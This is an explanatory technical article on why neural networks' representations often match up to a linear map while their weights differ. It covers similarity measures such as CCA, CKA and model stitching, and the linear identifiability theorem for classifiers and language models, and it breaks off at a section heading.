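# Why neural networks converge on the same representations up to a linear map, and why their weights need not

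## What does it mean for two networks to have learned the same thing?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Training the same network twice from different random starts produces two different sets of weights, yet the two networks often perform almost equally well. For more than a decade, researchers have asked what else such networks have in common. Their internal descriptions of the data are often close to linear transformations of one another, meaning that multiplying one by a suitable matrix approximately gives the other, but their weights can still look nothing alike. Both findings depend on how "the same" is defined.

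### Weights, functions and representations

The first layer of a neural network turns the input, such as the pixel values of an image, into a list of numbers. The next layer turns that list into another, and so on up to the output. Each number in a layer's list is the activation of one neuron. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. The examples below use relu, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

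Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define a representation as a function that assigns a vector to each input. Each layer of a network gives such a function, which maps an input to the layer's activations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, collect these vectors in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Most comparisons of representations use two such matrices, computed from the same inputs. If no layer is specified, the matrices usually come from the last layer before the network scores its possible outputs.

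That scoring step has a common form. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, describe a family of discriminative models, which assign probabilities to possible outputs y given an input x. The model computes a representation f(x) of the input and holds a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each candidate output. The score of y is the inner product f(x)·g(y): multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives probabilities:

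p(y given x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all candidates y′.

Suppose f(x) = (2, 1) for some photograph, g(cat) = (1, 0) and g(dog) = (0, 1). The scores for "cat" and "dog" are 2 and 1, so the model gives "cat" a probability of about 73%. An image classifier works this way, with labels as candidates. So does a language model, where x is the text so far and the candidates are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). In contrastive training, the candidates are a true match for x, such as another patch of the same image, and several distractors.

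### Three kinds of sameness

Two networks can have equal weights, equal outputs or equal representations. If they have the same architecture, equal weights guarantee equal outputs and representations, because both networks do the same arithmetic on any given input and so produce the same vector at every layer.

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights. Roeder and colleagues point out that the map from weights to functions is many-to-one, so even perfect knowledge of the function does not reveal which weights produced it. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that networks' representations are converging. They discuss weights separately, noting that different architectures may not even have compatible weight spaces.

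Networks with equal outputs can also have very different representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it so that its hidden activations on 1,024 training images, laid out as a picture, resembled two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. Keeping the predicted labels is a looser condition than keeping the outputs, but Braun and colleagues also tried changes that preserve the outputs exactly, and these could still scramble the pattern of similarities between the representations of different inputs. Ordinary training had not produced the elephants, so the demonstration doesn't show how different the representations of two normally trained networks tend to be.

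Researchers rarely know that two networks give the same outputs on every input. They know that the networks agree on a test set, or only that both have the same accuracy on it. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may come from easy inputs, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

Equal representations guarantee equal outputs only if the layers above them also match. If we exchange g(cat) and g(dog) in the example, the same vector (2, 1) now yields "dog". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) does derive functional similarity from representational similarity, but under different definitions. It treats representational similarity as functional similarity on one especially demanding task, reconstructing the input, which implies similarity on every task derived from the input. This kind of similarity concerns what could be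 read out of a representation, not what each network's upper layers actually read out to produce its outputs.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows how two networks can have one of the three kinds of sameness without the others. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. The input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, −1), so it computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. For x = 3 the hidden layer holds (3, 0) and the output is 3. For x = −2 it holds (0, 2) and the output is −2.

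Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and the output weights to (−1, 1). The network then computes −relu(−x) + relu(x), which still equals x. For x = 3, the hidden layer now holds (0, 3). The output is the same for every input and the representations differ only in the order of their entries, but all four weights have changed sign.

Averaging the two weight settings makes every weight zero, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. The network computes (1 − 2t)²x at a fraction t of the way along the straight line from one setting to the other, so its output has already fallen to x/4 a quarter of the way along. Averaging the two networks' *outputs* instead would still give x, and so would undoing the swap before averaging the weights.

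The same thing happens in networks of any size. *REPAIR* (2022) gives the general rule that reordering the rows of one layer's weight matrix, and the columns of the next layer's to match, leaves the function unchanged. Two networks can therefore learn the same set of neurons in different orders, so that their weights don't line up. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and reordering is only one of several ways to change the weights without changing the function. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives an example similar to the two-neuron case, using two deeper networks that each compute x or very nearly x. Merging them after a greedy procedure has paired up their neurons produces a network that reproduces neither, but a better pairing produces one that works. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) also matches up neurons when combining parent networks, and includes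 a toy example in which both parents have learned features A, B and C in different orders.

### The same up to what?

The two-neuron network and its swapped copy do not differ in any interesting sense. Researchers usually say that their representations are the same *up to* a permutation, or reordering, of the neurons. Klabunde and colleagues give this phrase a precise definition. We choose a class of transformations, which determines which differences matter, and count two representations as equivalent if some transformation in the class turns one into the other.

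The table lists the main classes, each containing the one above it. The last column gives a vector that another network might have in place of the hidden layer (relu(x), relu(−x)).

| Class | What it may do | What always survives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | Everything | (relu(x), relu(−x)) |
| Permutation | Reorder neurons | Each neuron's activations | (relu(−x), relu(x)) |
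| Orthogonal | Rotate or reflect | Lengths and angles | (abs(x)/√2, x/√2) |
| Invertible linear | Also stretch and shear | Whatever a weighted sum can extract | (relu(x), x) |
| Arbitrary one-to-one | Anything that keeps distinct vectors distinct | Which inputs the layer tells apart | (x³, 0) |

A suitable pair of output weights still recovers x in the first four rows, but not in the last, where the next layer would have to take a cube root. This makes equivalence up to a linear map especially important for discriminative models, whose final step is only an inner product. Roeder and colleagues prove that models with identical output probabilities have representations that are equivalent in this sense, provided the outputs are varied enough.

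Allowing a larger class of maps weakens the claim that two networks have learned the same thing, because more pairs qualify. Allowing all invertible linear maps already creates two problems. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison, any score that ignores invertible linear maps is the same for every representation. For example, in a three-neuron layer, a matrix can map any three linearly independent vectors onto any other three, so a perfect fit on three inputs is not evidence that the networks have learned the same thing. The paper also notes that training is sensitive to stretching and shearing, so a comparison that ignores them may discard real differences. Using many more inputs than neurons reduces the first problem but not the second, which is a reason to ask whether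 an orthogonal map would have been enough.

If any map between two networks is allowed, the claim that they have learned the same thing becomes empty. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a related kind of matching, between a network's internal states and the steps of a human-readable algorithm. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, the match reached 100% on a sentence-completion task for language models with random, untrained weights. Those models could not do the task, so the structure must have come from the maps.

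### From convergent learning to interpretability

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked this question about deep networks in roughly its present form. They trained four image classifiers from different random starts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%, so by the usual measure the four were interchangeable. The researchers then recorded each neuron's activations on the validation images and looked for its closest counterpart in another network.

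This tests whether two networks' neurons match up to a permutation, and the results were mixed. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. One proposed explanation is that networks may divide the same work differently. For example, one might use six neurons to represent variations among human faces while another uses five.

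Li and colleagues then tested a looser match by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. In the first two layers a few neurons were enough, about 4.7 on average in the first and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks learn to span common subspaces, but with different individual neurons as the axes. In the upper three layers the predictions were poor even when the sums could use every neuron. They did not know whether those layers really differed or the fitting had failed. They also noted that averaging the parameters of separately trained copies does not work well, and suggested matching up the neurons first, which is also the fix for the two-neuron network.

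The question matters in practice for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for circuits, small groups of neurons whose connecting weights carry out a recognisable computation. If the same circuits form in every network, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". If not, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year". They suspected that the first possibility was true, but called their evidence anecdotal. It included curve-detecting neurons that turned up in several image models.

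Equal performance is a poor reason to assume that a finding about one network holds for another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Every network scored at least 96%, so accuracy was almost useless for identifying which algorithm a network used. Comparing representations up to a linear map separated the algorithms. On a scale where values near 1 mean that two algorithms are indistinguishable by this comparison, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

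A fairer test of a finding is whether it holds in a retrained twin, a network with the same architecture and data but a new random start. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine such training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Trott tracked attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, and focused on previous-token heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads appeared in every run after roughly two billion tokens of training. Their location was less predictable, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. A claim that Pythia models develop a previous-token head early in training would therefore hold in the twin, but a claim about a particular head in layer 3 might not.

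## How can one tell whether two representations differ only by a linear map?

Let X and Y be the two networks' matrices of representations for the same n inputs. The most direct test is to look for a matrix B such that XB = Y, which exists if the representations differ only by a linear map. Separately trained networks never match exactly, so researchers need a score for how close they come. Klabunde and colleagues list more than thirty such scores, and the same pair of networks can score near 1 on one and near 0 on another.

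For most of the scores below, the researcher first subtracts each column's average, so that a constant shift of the whole representation does not change the score. In the formulas, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

### Fitting a map

**Linear regression** predicts each neuron of one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other:

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

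One test is to fit the best linear map B from representation X to representation Y and measure the share of the variation in Y that it reproduces, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the held-out version, the researcher fits B on one set of inputs and computes the score on another. If Y holds only a copy of one of X's neurons, X predicts Y perfectly but Y may predict very little of X, so a claim that two representations are equivalent needs a good fit in both directions. An invertible linear change to X doesn't change the score, because B can undo it. Stretching Y along one direction can change the score, because that direction then makes up more of the variation to be explained.

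**Orthogonal Procrustes** fitting allows only rotations and reflections:

distance = min over orthogonal Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

A Procrustes distance of 0 means a perfect fit. The distance also depends on the overall scale of the two matrices, so researchers commonly rescale both to the same scale first. If regression fits well in both directions but Procrustes fits badly, the map between the networks must stretch some directions more than others.

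**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** treats the two networks symmetrically. It looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average of these correlations. For two layers of equal width with no redundant neurons, the average is 1 exactly when an invertible linear map connects them. Replacing X with XA leaves the correlations unchanged, because every weighted sum of the new neurons is also a weighted sum of the old ones.

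The average CCA correlation gives every direction the same weight, even those along which the activations barely vary. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) describe a 50-dimensional layer that lines up perfectly with 50 of the 200 dimensions in another layer. CCA returns the same 50 perfect correlations whether the other 150 dimensions hold noise or useful information. Their variant, **SVCCA**, first reduces each layer to the directions that account for 99% of its variance and then applies CCA. In a 512-neuron layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, keeping only the top 25 directions that SVCCA found gave nearly the same accuracy as using the whole layer.

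Because of the reduction, SVCCA can give a low score to two representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. Let a and b be two uncorrelated signals of equal variance, and suppose one network holds (100a, b) and the other (a, 100b). An invertible matrix turns one into the other, so CCA gives a score of 1. SVCCA keeps only a from the first network and only b from the second, so it gives 0.

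### Comparing relations among the inputs

Other scores do not fit a map at all. They compare how the inputs relate to one another in each network. **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** starts from the inner products between all pairs of inputs, K = XXᵀ for one network and L = YYᵀ for the other. Each of these n × n matrices is called a kernel. In its usual linear form, CKA is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

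with the sums running over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine of the angle between the two kernels when each is written out as one long list. Rotating X leaves K unchanged, and rescaling X cancels out in the division. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is closely related to CCA, except that it weights each direction by its variance.

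**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** uses only the closest relations. For each input i, we find its k nearest neighbours in each network, S(i) and T(i), and average the share they have in common:

overlap = average over i of |S(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues preferred this score because they had found only a very weak trend with CKA in their first attempts. CKA also depends on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they doubted that such similarities mattered for their purpose.

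### Joining two networks

**Stitching** tests whether one network can work with another's representation. The researcher takes the lower layers of network f and the upper layers of network g, and trains a small map h between them:

F(x) = upper layers of g, applied to h(lower layers of f, applied to x)

The score is how well F performs the original task. It is informative only if the map h is simple. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses stitching layers with very low capacity, meant to align the representations, not to improve the model. If h can be any linear map plus a constant, it can undo any invertible linear change to f's representation.

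Good performance doesn't establish that the full representations match, since g's upper layers may depend on only a few directions. The map may also produce vectors that g itself never produces but that happen to lead to the right answer. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) explains some successful stitches between layers at very different depths this way.

The table sets out which changes leave each score the same. The row for stitching assumes that training finds the best possible h.

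| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | What a perfect score implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, X to Y | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged for X only | Y is a linear function of X |
| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The smaller layer is a linear function of the larger |
| SVCCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only if the same subspace is kept | The same, for the directions kept |
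| Orthogonal Procrustes | Unchanged | Changes, unless sizes are equalised first | Changes | An orthogonal map |
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | An orthogonal map and a rescaling |
| Neighbour overlap | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | The same neighbours, but no particular map |
| Stitching | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The upper layers can use what they receive |

### One pair, several scores

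Suppose a network represents three inputs as the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). A second network stretches the first axis by 3, giving (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1.5). The origin's nearest neighbour changes from the second point, at distance 1, to the third, at distance 1.5. The other two points still have the origin as their nearest neighbour, so the overlap for k = 1 falls to two thirds.

CCA stays at 1, as does R² in both directions, because the stretch is an invertible linear map. CKA falls to 0.75, and the best rotation and rescaling leaves 18% of the second network's variation unexplained. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves a similar result for two scores based on the order of distances. Rotations leave the scores unchanged, but unequal stretching can reverse which of two distances is larger.

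CKA can also be much higher than CCA. Suppose two networks have eleven uncorrelated neurons each. One neuron carries the same signal in both networks and has a variance of 100. The other ten have a variance of 1 and are unrelated across the networks. CKA is then 0.999, because the shared signal dominates the inner products. R² is 0.91, the shared signal's portion of the total variance. The average canonical correlation is only 0.09, because only one of the eleven directions matches. Whether the two representations are "nearly the same" depends on whether the ten low-variance neurons matter, which can't be determined from these three measures.

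### What equal kernels prove

A perfect match between kernels is a stronger result than linear equivalence. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the two networks' vectors for input i, and suppose that xᵢ·xⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ for every pair of inputs. Take any weights cᵢ and form the same weighted sum in both networks. Then

‖Σ cᵢyᵢ‖² = Σ cᵢcⱼ(yᵢ·yⱼ) = Σ cᵢcⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) = ‖Σ cᵢxᵢ‖²

We can now define a map that sends each xᵢ to yᵢ and each weighted sum of the x's to the same weighted sum of the y's. The map is consistent because if two weighted sums of the x's are equal, their difference has length zero, so the corresponding sums of the y's are also equal. It is linear and preserves every length, so it also preserves every angle. If the two layers have the same width, we can extend it to an orthogonal map of the whole space.

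*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) calls it a classical fact that two representations with equal kernels differ by an orthogonal map, and adds that the test inputs determine this map only on the directions their representations span. If all the test inputs are photographs of dogs, equal kernels may not show how the networks compare along directions that appear only in the representations of other photographs.

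The converse is false. In the stretched triangle example, a linear map connects the two networks, but their inner products differ. A low CKA is therefore not evidence against a linear map.

Shared neighbours are even weaker evidence. Suppose one network maps six inputs to the points 0, 1, 10, 11, 30 and 31 on a line, and another maps the same inputs to 10, 11, 30, 31, 0 and 1. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But the pairs are in a different order, so the best straight-line fit from one set of positions to the other explains only about a quarter of the variation.

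### When a linear map fits anything

The CCA of 1 for the triangle would not be useful evidence if we did not already know how the second triangle was made. A perfect fit is guaranteed when there are so few points for the number of dimensions, as with three points in a plane or three inputs to a three-neuron layer.

R² can be misleadingly high even when the fit isn't perfect. If we shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other, the R² on the inputs used for fitting averages p/(n − 1), where p is the number of independent dimensions in X and n is the number of inputs. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 768 dimensions, so shuffled data would give an average R² of 0.77 with 1,000 inputs and 0.08 with 10,000.

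The simplest protection is to test the fitted map on held-out data. If the pairing is meaningless, the map's R² on new inputs will typically be zero or negative. The same test works for CCA if the researcher chooses the weighted sums on one set of inputs and measures their correlations on another.

Reducing the number of dimensions also lowers the chance R². Keeping 64 of the 768 would lower it from 0.77 to 0.06 in the 1,000-input example. Roeder and colleagues warn that noisy dimensions can produce spuriously high correlations in CCA, so they use SVCCA. When they compared GPT-2 models, they repeated the analysis with 16, 64, 256 and 768 dimensions, which is safer than relying on one cut-off. However, a model's outputs may depend on a direction with little variance, so such directions are not necessarily noise.

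A third protection is to compute the score on shuffled pairs and check how far the real score exceeds it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses shuffling to calibrate any similarity score. It shows that CKA needs a baseline too, because its score for unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. A score that allows only rotations therefore avoids the guaranteed perfect fit, but wide networks can still inflate it. For neighbour overlap, the chance score is k/(n − 1) regardless of the networks' width, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

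### Which differences should count?

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should change when one representation is a stretched copy of the other. Raghu and colleagues wanted a score unchanged by any invertible linear map, to compare layers and architectures whose neurons have no natural correspondence. The usual justification for this invariance is that the next layer can compensate for the map. If X becomes XA and the next layer's weights W become A⁻¹W, the product is still XW, so the rest of the network receives the same input.

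Kornblith and colleagues accept that this seems intuitive but argue for orthogonal maps, partly because of the trouble with wide layers. Their deeper reason is that training is sensitive to stretching. In a linear model, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps) learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Stretching the inputs changes that order and can change the result if training stops early, while rotating them does not affect how the model learns. They also found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information. A score that discards scale can't distinguish two networks that agree only in their main directions from two that agree only in minor ones.

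*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related doubt about batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales each neuron's activations during training. This rescaling is an invertible linear map, but it changes how the network behaves.

Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights and checked whether each layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time when they measured similarity with linear CKA, 45.4% with regression and 1.4% with average CCA. This is strong evidence that CKA is better at telling the layers of such networks apart, but weaker evidence about linear maps, because a layer could be close to a linear function of several layers in the other network. The gap was also specific to the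 architecture, since all the scores they tried did reasonably well on Transformers, the design behind most language models.

Identifiability theory, which studies how much of a model its output probabilities determine, has since provided a more precise argument for linear maps. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) propose that a similarity score should be unaffected by exactly those changes that leave the output probabilities the same. In the earlier photograph example, f(x) = (2, 1), g(cat) = (1, 0) and g(dog) = (0, 1). If we stretch the first axis of the representation by 3 and shrink the first axis of the unembeddings to match, f(x) becomes (6, 1) and g(cat) becomes (1/3, 0), but the scores for "cat" and "dog" are still 2 and 1, and "cat" still has a probability of about 73%. If we do this for every input,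 CKA can fall even though no output has changed.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point about cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The stretch raises the cosine similarity of (1, 1) and (1, 0) from 0.71 to 0.95, though the stretched vectors hold the same information. From this perspective, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) calls measures that linear maps don't affect "the most natural choice".

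The two sides partly address different questions. The identifiability argument concerns what a finished model computes, while the other side's strongest points concern how training reaches that model and which geometry it tends to produce. Someone who plans to search by distance in the representation, or to keep training on top of it, has good reason to penalise a stretch, but there is little reason to do so when checking whether two classifiers are interchangeable before their final step.

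Even the identifiability argument does not fully support CCA. In the cat example, the change to the unembeddings had to undo the change to the representation exactly. But CCA applied to the representations alone gives a perfect score for any invertible linear map, even if the unembeddings do not undo it and the model's predictions therefore change. Nielsen and colleagues include the unembeddings in their own measure, but they regard the choice of measure as an open question.

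## Why should classifiers and language models agree up to a linear map at all?

The main answer is the theorem by Roeder and colleagues mentioned earlier, which links equal output probabilities to linearly equivalent representations. The proof uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities. Because the models score their outputs by inner products, each log-odds value is a weighted sum of the entries of f(x), so with enough of them we can solve for f(x). Two models with the same probabilities have the same log-odds, so both representations are linear functions of the same list of numbers.

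### The proof

Let the first model have representation f and unembeddings g, and the second f′ and g′, all with M entries. Suppose that, for every input x, each output has the same probability under both models.

We pick one output y₀ as a reference and compare another output y with it. In the ratio p(y given x) / p(y₀ given x), the sum over all candidates cancels, which leaves exp(f(x)·g(y)) / exp(f(x)·g(y₀)). The second model's ratio has the same value. Taking logarithms gives

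f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

This is one linear equation connecting the two representations of x. Using M different outputs y₁, …, y_M in place of y gives M equations. Let L be the square matrix whose columns are the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the same matrix for the second model. The M equations become

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

where ᵀ means exchanging a matrix's rows and columns. If L and L′ have inverses, we can solve for the second representation:

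f′(x) = Af(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ

The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every input. If each input could have its own matrix, the result would be trivial.

L and L′ have inverses only if their columns are linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others. This is the diversity condition. M independent differences require at least M + 1 outputs, so a two-dimensional representation needs at least three outputs.

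Roeder and colleagues impose the condition on both models. Nielsen and colleagues impose it on only one, but also require that model's representations to span the whole space. This is enough. Suppose the columns of a matrix F are the first model's representations of M inputs, chosen so that they are linearly independent, and the columns of F′ are the second model's representations of the same inputs. Then LᵀF = L′ᵀF′. The left side is invertible, so L′ᵀ and F′ must be too.

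Many models also add a separate bias to each output's score. The same steps then give f′(x) = Af(x) + c for some constant vector c, so the map may include a shift.

### Two maps, one matrix

If the representation changes by A, the unembeddings have to compensate:

g′(y) − g′(y₀) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹(g(y) − g(y₀))

For example, let f(x) = (1, 2), let three outputs have the unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and let A have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Then Af(x) = (4, 2), and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ has the rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1).

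| Output | First unembedding | Score with (1, 2) | Second unembedding | Score with (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −3 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −3 |

Both models give the three outputs probabilities of 26.8%, 72.7% and 0.5%.

We can also recover the second model's representation from these probabilities and its unembeddings alone. Relative to output 3, the log-odds of outputs 1 and 2 are 4 and 5, and the second model's unembedding differences are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1.5). If its representation is (a, b), then a = 4 and 0.5a + 1.5b = 5, so b = 2. No other representation would give the same predictions with those unembeddings.

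The compensation applies only to differences between unembeddings. Adding (5, 5) to all three of the second model's unembeddings raises every score by 30, so the probabilities stay the same. Roeder and colleagues' claim that a matrix also connects the unembeddings themselves is therefore slightly too strong. In one dimension, a model with unembeddings 0 and 1 gives the same probabilities as a model with the same representation and unembeddings 1 and 2, yet no matrix turns 0 into 1. Nielsen and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the relation for differences. The problem doesn't affect the result for representations.

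### When the outputs are not varied enough

If we remove the third output from the example, only one difference remains, (1, −1). The representations (1, 2) and (11, 12) now give the same log-odds of −1. A second network could therefore add a different multiple of (1, 1) to the representation of each input without changing any predictions. The two networks' representations then need not be related by a linear map.

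Having M + 1 outputs is not always enough. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three outputs and two dimensions, where the unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences between these vectors all lie along the second axis, so the first coordinate of the representation has no effect on the probabilities. Adding a cosine term to that coordinate gives a second model with identical predictions, but its representation is not a linear transformation of the first model's.

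Roeder and colleagues consider the diversity condition mild, because M + 1 randomly initialised unembeddings almost never have linearly dependent differences, but this requires more outputs than dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues put GPT-2's vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, far more than its number of dimensions. Some image classifiers have too few outputs. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, studied two classifiers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which allow at most 999 independent differences. That is enough for the vision transformer, which has 768 dimensions, but not for the ResNet-50, which has 2,048. At least 1,049 dimensions of the ResNet-50's last representation therefore have no influence on the relative scores of the labels. A classifier with ten classes can satisfy the condition only if its last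 representation has at most nine dimensions.

Marconato and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that does not need the diversity condition. It applies to the part of the representation that can affect the probabilities. If the representations fill the whole space, this part is their projection onto the span of the unembedding differences. Two models have the same probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps connect these parts of their representations and the matching parts of their unembeddings, with the same kind of compensation as before. The full representations may differ in dimension. In the ripple example, a one-dimensional model could keep only the second coordinate, which is the only one that affects the predictions, and use the unembeddings 0, 1 and −1. It would make the same predictions as both two-dimensional models and match each of them on that coordinate.

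They call the number of dimensions in this part the model's effective complexity and prove that it depends only on the probabilities the model predicts. All models with the same predictions therefore use the same number of dimensions to make them, even if their widths differ.

Researchers often find linear patterns in language models. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part of the representation that affects predictions, some linear properties hold either in all models that assign the same probabilities or in none of them, which explains the paper's title. Outside that part, vectors that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in another.

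Yet parallel vectors appear in ordinary plots of real models' representations, even though these plots include the unconstrained part. If that part held large arbitrary distortions, they would dominate the plots. Marconato and colleagues conclude that trained models' representations vary less than the theorem allows. Perhaps the diversity condition happens to hold, or the architecture and training method add constraints. In the second case, the theorem only partly explains why trained networks agree.

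Networks that predict numbers need slightly fewer outputs than classifiers. Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, considered networks that solve several regression tasks, each with its own weighted sum of a shared representation. These networks have no normalising sum to cancel, so they need no reference output. If the representations span their M-dimensional space, M tasks with linearly independent weights are enough to determine them up to a linear map.

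### What the two models must have in common

Training, architecture and data don't appear in the theorem, so it applies to any model with the same scoring step, including BERT, which predicts words hidden from a sentence. The two models can have different architectures. For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain why two models would make the same predictions.

Marconato and colleagues give the usual argument. If two models can each represent the data distribution exactly, and each fits it as well as possible, then both reproduce its probabilities and so match each other. They also explain why this might fail. A fixed number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can represent, and perhaps no number would be enough. The exponentials in the formula never reach zero, so a model gives some probability to every possible text, even those that never occur. The argument also assumes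 that training doesn't get stuck short of the best fit.

The theorem covers models trained on different data only if they learn the same conditional distribution, meaning the same probabilities for the outputs given each input. This is conceivable for labelled photographs, since a network could learn the right label for any given photograph from a collection of mostly cats or one of mostly dogs. Matching distributions are less likely for text. After "The patient was", a model trained on hospital notes and a model trained on news stories should give different probabilities to the next word, so the theorem does not apply to that input. It can still apply to other inputs, because A depends only on the unembeddings and the equation f′(x) = Af(x) holds for each input on which the probabilities match.

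The models must also have the same possible outputs. Language models from different developers often don't, because they divide text into different tokens. Marconato and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a similar result holds for the tokens two vocabularies share. A photograph and its caption are different inputs, so explaining agreement between image models and language models requires other theorems, which a later section covers. Finally, the models' probabilities must be exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that near-equality in the usual sense is not enough, as the next section explains.

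### Earlier layers

The proof relies on the inner product that comes directly after f(x), so it covers only the last representation. A network could distort an earlier layer nonlinearly and undo the distortion in later layers without changing its predictions.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, proved a weaker result for earlier layers. Suppose that every training run that reaches the best possible loss computes the same outputs, and that the layers above the chosen one stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + s. Then the chosen layer's representations in two such runs match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

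ε = cΔ√(2s + s²)

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. If the upper layers preserve distances exactly, s is 0 and so is the error. But the bound grows quickly. The square root is 0.14 when s is 0.01 and 0.46 when s is 0.1.

Nelson and colleagues regard the condition on distances as mild and note that several popular training techniques push networks towards it, though they admit that it is hard to test. The condition seems demanding for classifiers. A network that gives nearly the same output for every photograph of a cat has to shrink the differences between those photographs at some point, and the bound may be too loose to be useful for layers below that point.

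### The first experiments

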